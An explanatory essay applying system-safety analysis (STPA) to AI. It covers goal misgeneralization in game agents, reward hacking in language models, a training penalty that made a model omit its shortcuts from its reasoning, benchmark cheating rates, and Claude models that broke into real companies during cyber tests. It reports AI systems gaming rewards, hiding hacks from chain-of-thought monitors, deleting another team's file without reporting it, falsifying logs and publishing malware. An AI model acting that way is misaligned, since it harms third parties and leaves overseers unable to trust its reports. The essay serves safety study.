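*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to agents, which are language models that can take actions through other software. Its example is a calendar agent that can read events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues.

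The loss is a leak of private information, and the dangerous behavior is including that information in an email. The resulting written requirement is that notifications contain only essential details of the event unless the user authorizes more. This requirement then becomes a rule that software can enforce: every email must exclude data that is private from its recipient. A separate program would check each email before it is sent and block any that break the rule.

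This is the most complete chain among these studies because it runs from a loss to a rule the agent cannot bypass. The rule works the same way whether the agent made a mistake, followed an attacker's instructions or had a goal of its own. Doshi and colleagues checked a mathematical model of the arrangement and found no leaks in any sequence of steps up to a set length. The guarantee depends on private data being labeled correctly, and they had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

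They chose an agent with one narrow task because general-purpose agents can do so many things that it is difficult to write precise requirements for them. Dobbe similarly calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and recommends simpler models for many safety-critical uses.

Other researchers have applied STPA to more capable systems. Mylius applied it to frontier AI, the most advanced models, and found that it can identify causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. Working from public documents, they found gaps in the arrangements around the agents, including responsibilities with no publicly named owner. They caution that other analysts could draw a different control structure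 from the same documents and find different hazards.

An analysis can also show that a system has no adequate controls. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework applies to AI more capable than humans. But they argue that if designers try to draw a control structure for such a system and find that none would work, the designers have learned that they should not build it.

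## Game-playing agents that pursued the wrong goal

An unintended goal was only a possibility in the hazard analyses of insulin controllers and automatic brakes. Researchers have produced such goals in agents that play video games and observed how the agents behaved. The games are harmless, and their rules are simple enough for researchers to tell whether the fault lay in the reward or elsewhere.

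### A boat that never finished the race

In 2016, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

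The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, describes the points as a shaping reward, which is given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behavior earns the most unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that the boat would lose by moving back whatever it gained by moving forward, so a lap of the lagoon would earn nothing.

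In STPA, the boat race is an example of a flawed requirement. The developers' unsafe control action was to use the game's score as the reward even though the score could rise without the boat finishing. They did this because their process model of the game was wrong. A careful reader could have found this gap, like the clause missing from Mars Polar Lander's specification, by comparing the written measure with its purpose. An analyst can ask how a player could score well without finishing, and needs no theory of learning to do so. Asking such questions has not eliminated reward hacking, which still occurs in current language models.

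OpenAI suggested several remedies, including learning from human players and inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. It warned that, with the second approach, an agent trained on racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that the penalty is also small in a game with higher stakes. This could happen even if every reward in the training games were correct.

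### A coin that was always in the same place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well agents handle levels they have not seen. A program can generate any number of levels, which vary widely in difficulty. In every level, the character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and monsters in between. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

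Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, giving it a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. The result was consistent across several training runs.

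Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and measured how often this happened. On 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved, their agent collected it 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

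*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports another replication, in which making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's reward. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it would have. The coin may therefore have influenced the agent somewhat, but it explains little of what the agent did.

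The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on it. Training with a correct reward had therefore produced two different wrong targets in the same agent, moving right for the actor and the wall for the critic.

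### Why training does not settle the goal

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into actions. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy π with a high expected reward, which is the average over the training levels:

J(π) = Σ p(ℓ) × V(π, ℓ)

Here p(ℓ) is the probability that level ℓ comes up in training, and V(π, ℓ) is the average reward the policy earns on it. A level that never comes up has zero probability, so it adds nothing to the sum. Two policies that earn the same average reward on every training level therefore have the same J, even if they behave very differently on other levels.

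For example, suppose one policy heads for the coin and another runs right. Both survive the obstacles in 90% of levels, and the coin is worth 10. When the coin has been moved, the policy that runs right still touches it by accident in half of the levels. The expected rewards are then:

| Levels with a moved coin | Heads for the coin | Runs right |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the original training | 9 | 9 |
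| 2% | 9 | 8.92 |
| All, as in the test | 9 | 5 |

If the coin is never moved in training, the reward doesn't favor either policy. If it is moved in 2% of the levels, the policy that heads for the coin does better by less than 1%. In the real experiment, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, so even a small difference can be enough.

Shah and colleagues conclude that a correct specification is not enough to produce the intended goal. They argue that misgeneralization can occur whenever two settings of a model's parameters both do well in training but behave differently in new conditions. Their definition of goal misgeneralization does not require the model to want anything or to represent a goal internally.

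Something other than the reward must then determine which policy the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal if it is simpler to recognize than the real one or is achieved more often. In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. It trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, though half of them were useless.

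The policies a model favors at the start of training can also affect the result. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simplified model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. The model switches between fixed policies and learns only how often to use each. Training gradually eliminates every policy that earns less than the best. Among policies tied for the best, the one the model used most often at the start increases its lead, because training strengthens a policy whenever the model uses it and earns an above-average reward. The analysis leaves out that training a real network also changes the policies themselves.

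An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that is simply incompetent. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own negative rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it just got stuck. Nobody had designed the agent to misgeneralize, so this example is better evidence than CoinRun that the problem can arise unintentionally.

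Improving an agent's skills may not help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans toward the wrong goal, a more accurate model of its surroundings could help it reach that goal more effectively.

### A control algorithm that nobody wrote

In STPA, the CoinRun agent has a flawed control algorithm, because it moves right when it should go back for the coin. But no programmer wrote that rule, so the assumption that people write a controller's behavior does not hold. The algorithm also may not be the only part at fault. The agent might detect the coin and ignore it, or it might not represent the coin at all, in which case its process model is wrong too. This distinction did not affect the repair for Mars Polar Lander, but it could here, because an agent that cannot recognize coins needs different training from one that recognizes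 them and runs past.

An engineer could reply that people chose the training levels. The benchmark's designers put the coin at the end, and Langosco and colleagues kept it there to see what would happen. The developers could also have fixed the problem easily. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. An analyst could record the fault as an unsafe control action by the developers, as with the insulin agent trained only on patients who eat at noon.

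The training levels did not determine which rule the agent would learn, but written specifications leave things open too. The specification for Mars Polar Lander did not determine whether the programmers would reset the stored touchdown value. Engineers could, however, read the lander's code to see what the programmers had done, which they could not do for the agent's rule.

Shah and colleagues have an example in which engineers could also read what a program had learned. An assistant learns to book flights from a customer's past choices by giving a weight to cost, stops and night travel. If fares are in hundreds of dollars, the customer's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, and the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2. For one of her past choices, the scores are:

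| Flight | Real weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| $700, nonstop, night (her choice) | −10 | 9 |
| $400, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| $800, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights match both of the customer's recorded choices. But given a nonstop day flight for $300 and a nonstop night flight for $900, the assistant would pick the night flight, because it scores 11 against 3. An engineer would see at once from the three weights that the assistant prefers expensive flights, but nobody can check a network with millions of parameters this way.

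The reply also depends on developers knowing which feature to vary, but every training set holds countless features constant, and the one that matters is easy to identify only after a failure. In another example from Shah and colleagues, a hypothetical assistant learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange its user's meetings with friends, and always books restaurants. Its developers chose the training data, but they would have had to think of a pandemic to see what was missing.

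A computer can do some of this searching. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the substitute goal there can lead to a poor result on the real one. They prove that ordinary training can end with an agent that has the wrong goal if such levels are rare enough, because training stops once the agent's average score is close to the best possible, and failures on a few levels hardly lower that average.

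Their alternative trains the agent on levels chosen to maximize its regret, the gap between its reward and the best achievable on a level. In the CoinRun example, the policy that runs right has a regret of only 0.08 when 2% of the coins are moved, but a regret of 9 on a level where it misses the coin. A program that selects levels for high regret would keep choosing levels like that until the agent learned to go for the coin, without developers having to know in advance which wrong goal to look for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained successfully in this way does nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available levels.

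This result is the best support for treating the choice of training levels as a design decision. But it assumes that developers can generate levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, and that they can reward the agent correctly on those levels. That is realistic for a maze, but much less realistic for an assistant that may one day face a pandemic. In the team's experiments on small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents that pursued the wrong goal.

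So the design reply is right about who is responsible, and usually about how to fix the fault once someone has found it. It helps less with prevention, because designers can't tell from their choice of training data which rule the agent will learn.

### What an analyst could have listed beforehand

An analyst could have found the CoinRun hazard without guessing the agent's goal. Suppose the loss is a level that ends without the coin, and the hazard is that the agent leaves the coin behind. In the third step of STPA, the analyst identifies when each command is unsafe. One such case is moving right while the coin is on the agent's left. The analyst could then have checked the training levels and found that none contain this situation. The obvious next step would have been to test the agent with a moved coin, which would have revealed the problem.

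Other cases would have been harder for an analyst to list in advance. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed any monster that ran into them. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An analyst would have had to foresee that the agent's own success would create a situation missing from its training. Agents trained on 100-step games encountered that situation and learned to behave correctly.

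Naming the hazard is enough if a separate device can detect it and prevent the loss, as the rubber edge on the clinic's door does. A program could pause the game whenever the character passes a coin, but it would first have to recognize the coin, just as a guard on a car would have to recognize a hazard.

Naming the goal helps analysts find loss scenarios, because it suggests where the agent will fail. An analyst who knows that the CoinRun agent runs right, for example, will suspect every level where the coin is elsewhere. But a wrong guess about the goal can mislead. An analyst who inspected only the agent's critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall, and would have expected it to stop there.

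Armstrong and colleagues tried to have software list the possible goals. Their system compared the rewarded training scenes with unlabeled scenes from 50 new levels and produced two candidates, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected 71.70% of the moved coins, compared with 59.13% before. Some of the team work for the company that owns the method, and the method needed scenes from the new kind of level to reveal the ambiguity.

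### The same failure in language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 multiple-choice math problems in which the correct answer was always option A. The rewards were all correct, but a model could earn them either by solving the problems or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

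With the biased training, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. Some models could still solve the problems but chose A even after working out the right number in their written reasoning. Another language model acting as a judge found this in about 66% of answers from one version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct final number, found it in about 19%, so the exact rate is uncertain.

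Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not adopt the shortcut under the same training, which is further evidence that the data alone does not determine what a model learns. This doesn't establish that larger size protects models in general, since Llama 3.1-8B was among the larger models tested, and the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

The tendency to choose A also spread to questions on other subjects, and 200 more training steps with shuffled answers did not always remove it. In two of the three training runs, a small Qwen2.5 model still chose A for about 84% of those questions. An engineer who checked only the math problems could wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

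Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme case. They trained a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers only on questions labeled A. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer them, but it had learned to respond as Alice, who refused them. Because the team built in the two characters, the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but not that it is common.

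In ordinary use, a model may have learned to satisfy the person checking its work. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. The model might learn to report whether the code is correct or what the human engineer would conclude. Both policies give the same answers throughout training but differ on code that would fool the engineer.

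### Predicting what a model will learn

If developers could predict what a model will learn from its training, they could include an unintended goal in a hazard analysis before it appeared. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, made some progress toward such predictions with simple agents that searched mazes for colored shapes. They trained 108 agents on one goal or on two in succession, then measured which object each agent preferred in 276 new pairings. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. A simple mathematical model fitted to agents trained in one stage predicted the preferences of agents trained in two, though not perfectly.

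Even in mazes, it is hard to find a general rule for which feature an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed color more than shape. Brown and Young's later agents tended to follow shape more than color, so an analyst who applied that finding to the earlier agent would have predicted the wrong choice.

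The evidence is mixed on whether a language model's misbehavior can be predicted from its training data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, generated 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary training data but cause behavior a reader would not expect, such as resisting shutdown. They asked machine-learning researchers to predict a side effect of each of 64 datasets. The researchers were right 63% of the time and a leading language model was right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a model could help an analyst screen training data if the analyst already has a list of behaviors to ask about.

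In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) set a broader forecasting task. They trained models to show more of one trait, such as cooperation, and measured the effect on 23 others. Forecasts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of only about 0.35 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some effects were the opposite of what one would expect from human psychology. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

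Predicting the size of an effect is also difficult. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tested a method that estimates unintended behavior before training. In one case, the method predicted a rate of 23.2%, but the rate after training was 63.4%. The prediction would still have been a useful warning, since simpler checks of the data predicted no effect.

The best predictor in Hunter and colleagues' study was the result of giving other models the same training, which had a correlation of 0.71. Developers could therefore test a dataset on a small model before using it on a large one. Many of the datasets that Ye and colleagues developed on a model with 1.7 billion parameters had the same side effects in other models, including larger ones. But developers learn only about the behavior they measure in such a test. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills used to train Anthropic's Claude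 Opus 4.7. Anthropic discovered only after release that the dataset had made the model more dishonest, and used the finding to improve the training of the next version.

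## A training penalty that changed what a model reported

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A person or another program can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of cheating. In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. By the end, the model wrote much less about its shortcuts, but its solutions showed no sign that it was taking fewer.

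### Why developers read a model's reasoning

While training one of its most advanced models, OpenAI used a second model, GPT-4o, to look for reward hacking in the first model's work on programming tasks. *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that with access to the first model's written reasoning, GPT-4o was much better at this than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. The reasoning often included an explicit plan to subvert the task. It may not have included everything that influenced the model, but reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete.

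*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warned that it might be fragile. The paper also asked developers to consider how their development decisions would affect such monitoring, though in Google's run the damage came from an error rather than a decision.

### What the percentages measure

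The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google went back to an existing run that was not part of any production model. It took three measurements, each with a different base:

| What Google measured | Change during training | Base of the percentage |
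|---|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking | Down 61% | How often the terms appeared at the start |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% | How often the features appeared at the start |
| Reward hacks the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% | All reward hacks at that point in training |

None of these is a count of reward hacks. To get a total, a reader has to assume that one of the first two measurements tracks the number of hacks, and the two assumptions give opposite answers. Suppose the model made 1,000 reward hacks in some number of tasks at the start of training. The same number of tasks at the end would then give:

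| | Start | End, if all hacks rose by 26% | End, if mentioned hacks fell by 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 888 | 801 | 346 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | 198 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 | 544 |

The first assumption is more plausible, because the 26% comes from the solutions. The 61% comes from the model's wording, and a model can take the same shortcut but mention it once instead of three times. But a solution can share features with a reward hack without being one, so the total remains uncertain. The number of silent hacks rose under both assumptions. It could have fallen only if the total had dropped by more than 69%, which would be hard to reconcile with the change in the solutions.

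Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This comparison is the best evidence that the penalty caused the change, since models might also write less about their shortcuts as they become more practiced. Two small runs are still weak evidence of how large the effect would be in another model.

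### How a penalty can favor silence

A simple calculation shows why such a penalty can fail. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a programming test and loses 0.5 points if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Its expected reward is

R = p − 0.5 × m

where p is the chance of passing and m is the chance that the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Suppose also that an honest attempt passes 60% of the time and a shortcut passes 90% of the time:

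| Behavior | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The penalty makes honest work more rewarding than a reported shortcut, as its designers would want. But an unreported shortcut still gets the highest reward, so training makes it more likely. The model doesn't need to intend to hide anything. Training reinforces whatever behavior the reward favors, as it did with the boat that circled a lagoon for points.

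The penalty would succeed if the model could not take the shortcut well without writing about it. For example, if shortcuts it didn't mention passed only 50% of the time, honest work would earn the most. The danger therefore depends on how well a model can reason without writing its reasoning down, and on how much it can control what it writes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down and their ability to control what they do write. Models that predicted text better after their first stage of training could also do more unwritten reasoning, and some architecture changes also increased it. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is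 to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

Developers may release a model without knowing how much control it has over its reasoning. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test for it did not yet exist.

### A gauge that adjusts to its reader

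In STAMP's terms, the model's written reasoning is a sensor because it gives developers feedback from the model, and training on that reasoning changes the sensor itself.

A boiler's pressure gauge can stick at 5 bar and show that reading whatever the pressure is. The operator can discover the fault by changing the pressure and watching the needle, and can fix it by replacing the gauge. The operator's reaction to the reading has no effect on the needle.

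Suppose that whenever the gauge reads too high, the operator turns its calibration screw slightly to bring the reading down. This does not change the boiler's pressure. After a few months, the gauge shows normal pressure while the boiler is close to bursting. The needle still rises and falls with the pressure, so the gauge would pass the test for a stuck needle. A more attentive operator would make things worse, because they would notice more high readings and turn the screw more often.

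The penalty in Google's run had a similar effect. A developer who relied on the reasoning alone would have seen far fewer mentions of hacking and concluded that the training was working. The developer's process model would then have been wrong, and the error would have made further checks seem unnecessary.

This breaks, or at least stretches, the assumption that a component's interests do not shape the feedback it reports. No one planned this model's omissions, whereas attackers at Natanz controlled what the operators' screens showed. A closer parallel is an organization that punishes employees for bad news, where reports improve while the problems stay the same and no one has to plan the deception. A manager who suspects this can ask an employee in confidence what is happening. The equivalent for a model is to ask it directly, but the UK's AI Security Institute found this unreliable. Models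 did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and called it wrong less than half the time. They sometimes described it as allowed, and may have misunderstood the rules.

### An ordinary error in the training procedure

The cause of the problem fits STPA well. The unsafe control action is the training procedure penalizing the model based on its written reasoning, and reversing it gives the constraint that the reward must not depend on that text. An analyst can then look for loss scenarios, such as a technical error that passes the whole transcript to the program that calculates the reward. Developers can prevent this as they would any other unwanted data flow, by removing the reasoning before the transcript reaches that program and testing that it is gone.

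Anthropic has made the same kind of error more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an essay from the safety organization Redwood Research, describes a fault that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The fault affected three models (Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier fault had exposed a much smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of its training.

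Exposure alone does not establish how much the models changed, because that depends on what the reward function did with the text. The repetition is more informative. The essay's main complaint is that Anthropic did not respond to the first error by adding a check that would have caught the second, and an investigator using CAST would ask why it did not. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning in its risk report, so protecting that reasoning was not a priority, and that the errors may not reflect how carefully the company handles more central safeguards.

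Keeping the reasoning away from the reward may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in toy environments where penalizing something only in a model's final output also made it disappear from the model's reasoning. For example, a model that lost reward for mentioning in its output that it had cheated also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, which was not penalized.

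Google's comparison run does not show this effect, since mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant once the reasoning was out of view. The results may differ because of the tasks, the models or the kind of penalty. But if the effect also occurs in realistic training, the constraint on the reward needs to cover more than the reasoning. Developers routinely penalize bad outputs, and stopping would defeat much of the purpose of training.

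### Whether a correction stays where engineers put it

The engineers of the 2001 Mars lander added one line to reset a stored value, and had no reason to expect this to affect the lander's radio. But in a learned component, both a flaw and its correction can affect behavior that seems unrelated. The penalty in Google's run was a correction, and it changed what the model reported, either in addition to or instead of changing the behavior it was meant to stop.

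*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training language models on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm made them hack more in tasks where it would do serious harm. The rate of successful hacking in those tasks rose from 28% to 78%. In another test, the researchers trained models only on tasks without oversight, and successful hacking that required evading oversight still rose from 23% to 50%.

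The researchers wrote all of the experiment's tasks with a similar structure, which may have helped the behavior carry over. The extra training affected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 more than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini all succeeded at reward hacking in more than half of the tasks that required both causing serious harm and evading oversight.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Anthropic found a similar pattern in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misaligned behavior.

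A developer who finds a faulty reward in one training task therefore cannot assume that fixing the task also fixes the model. The model may already behave differently elsewhere, and the developer has to test for that separately. Training against minor cheating might likewise reduce serious cheating, but the experiment with minor and serious harm did not test this.

Instructions are a gentler correction than training because they don't change the model's parameters. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 advanced models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes came from cheating, so only 26.1% of attempts were honest solutions.

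The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. They cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the stricter wording increased cheating in four. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions toward probing the computers that ran the test, so an engineer who checked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

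### The same scenarios with different models

Kouremetis kept the models fixed and changed the instructions. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, instead compares 20 models on the same 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which each model cheated.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

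The results varied widely:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the first two models is too small to mean much, but chance cannot explain a range from 0.8% to 62.8%. The scenarios were the same, so the difference must come largely from the models. An engineer could therefore change the rate of cheating almost eightyfold by swapping one model for another, even though the control structure diagram for the shared file store would stay the same.

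Google's three models also differ a great deal from one another, so knowing who developed a model doesn't replace testing it. The UK institute reached a compatible conclusion from its own cybersecurity tests, attributing cheating substantially to the details of how developers train a model and "not just raw capability", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When they cheated, GPT-5 models mostly searched the internet and attacked other systems, while Claude models got around the restrictions on their test environment.

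These results support the view that misalignment needs study in its own right, because looking only at the surrounding system would miss a very large source of variation. They do not show that the surrounding system is unimportant, because Gray Swan held the scenarios fixed and so did not measure how much a better design would have reduced cheating by the worst models. An agent without permission to delete other teams' files could not have deleted that one, however often it cheated.

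### Independent sensing as the remedy

A system safety engineer would treat the model's account of its own behavior as a sensor that training had altered, and would advise the developers to use another sensor that training does not affect. Leveson's school gives the same advice for falsified readings at an enrichment plant, and it would have helped in Google's training run. Google could recognize silent reward hacks only because it had some evidence of them other than the model's own account.

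Independent records are often available. In the scenario with the shared files, the storage system could log every deletion and alert the other team. That would work whether the agent's reasoning mentioned the deletion, omitted it or gave a false reason for it.

The log has to be kept where the agent can't change it, because a record that the agent can change is no more independent than its written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and falsified some records of their actions. InternetUA reports that the agents had escaped from a controlled test and were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, and calls the incident a prominent example of reward hacking.

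Independent sensors also tend to reveal less than the altered sensor they would replace. GPT-4o caught much less reward hacking by monitoring actions and outputs than by monitoring reasoning. The same action can be innocent or harmful depending on its purpose. For example, an agent might delete a test file because the file is obsolete or because the test would expose an error. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

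Developers could also monitor a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works. OpenAI lists actions and activations as alternatives to monitoring written reasoning, though it has so far relied on the reasoning as well. Activations are closer to a direct measurement than the model's own text, but training adjusts the network that produces them, so a penalty based on activations could change them too.

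The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as one advanced AI agent reviewing another's actions and reasoning, alongside conventional network monitoring. The institute's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Using several kinds of evidence still makes sense, because an agent that leaves a shortcut out of its reasoning may leave traces of it in a network log.

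The check also has to stay independent of training. Suppose a company tries ten training recipes and checks each resulting model against a log that played no part in the reward. If it keeps the model with the fewest logged violations, it may get the most honest model or the one whose violations the log is least able to detect. The more recipes the company compares this way, the more the log becomes part of the training. The company can guard against this by having people examine a sample of the chosen model's work by hand, and by not using what they find to choose among recipes.

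## Claude models that broke into real companies during misconfigured tests

Developers can also misjudge an accident by accepting a model's written reasoning without checking it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company mainly blamed the test setup. Six weeks later, after checking those statements against the models' behavior, it concluded that the models had also been at fault.

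### Four incidents in tests that should have been sealed

Before it releases a model, Anthropic measures how well the model can attack computer systems. One kind of test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises described here. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, because they would have interfered with the measurement.

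The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. In fact, a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither company knew about it. The prompts also didn't say which systems belonged to the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, made up of seven runs that each involved 10 to 34 hours of work:

| Model | Runs | What happened |
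|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to give up, and later broke into another organization's system. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It mistook a real company with nearly the same name for its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. |
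| Internal research model | 1 | It lost its target, broke into a neighboring system and stopped when it recognized a real company. |

Mythos 5 made the most extensive effort. It had read that an employee of the fictional company would install a certain package, and planned to publish a malicious one under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It spent most of the run trying to get an account there, and looked for money to pay for a phone number. It eventually published the package, which PyPI removed within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.

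Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The search relied on an AI agent and missed the fourth incident, from January 2026. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The four incidents do not include a UK government test in which the testers deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers that test.

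### The July and September diagnoses

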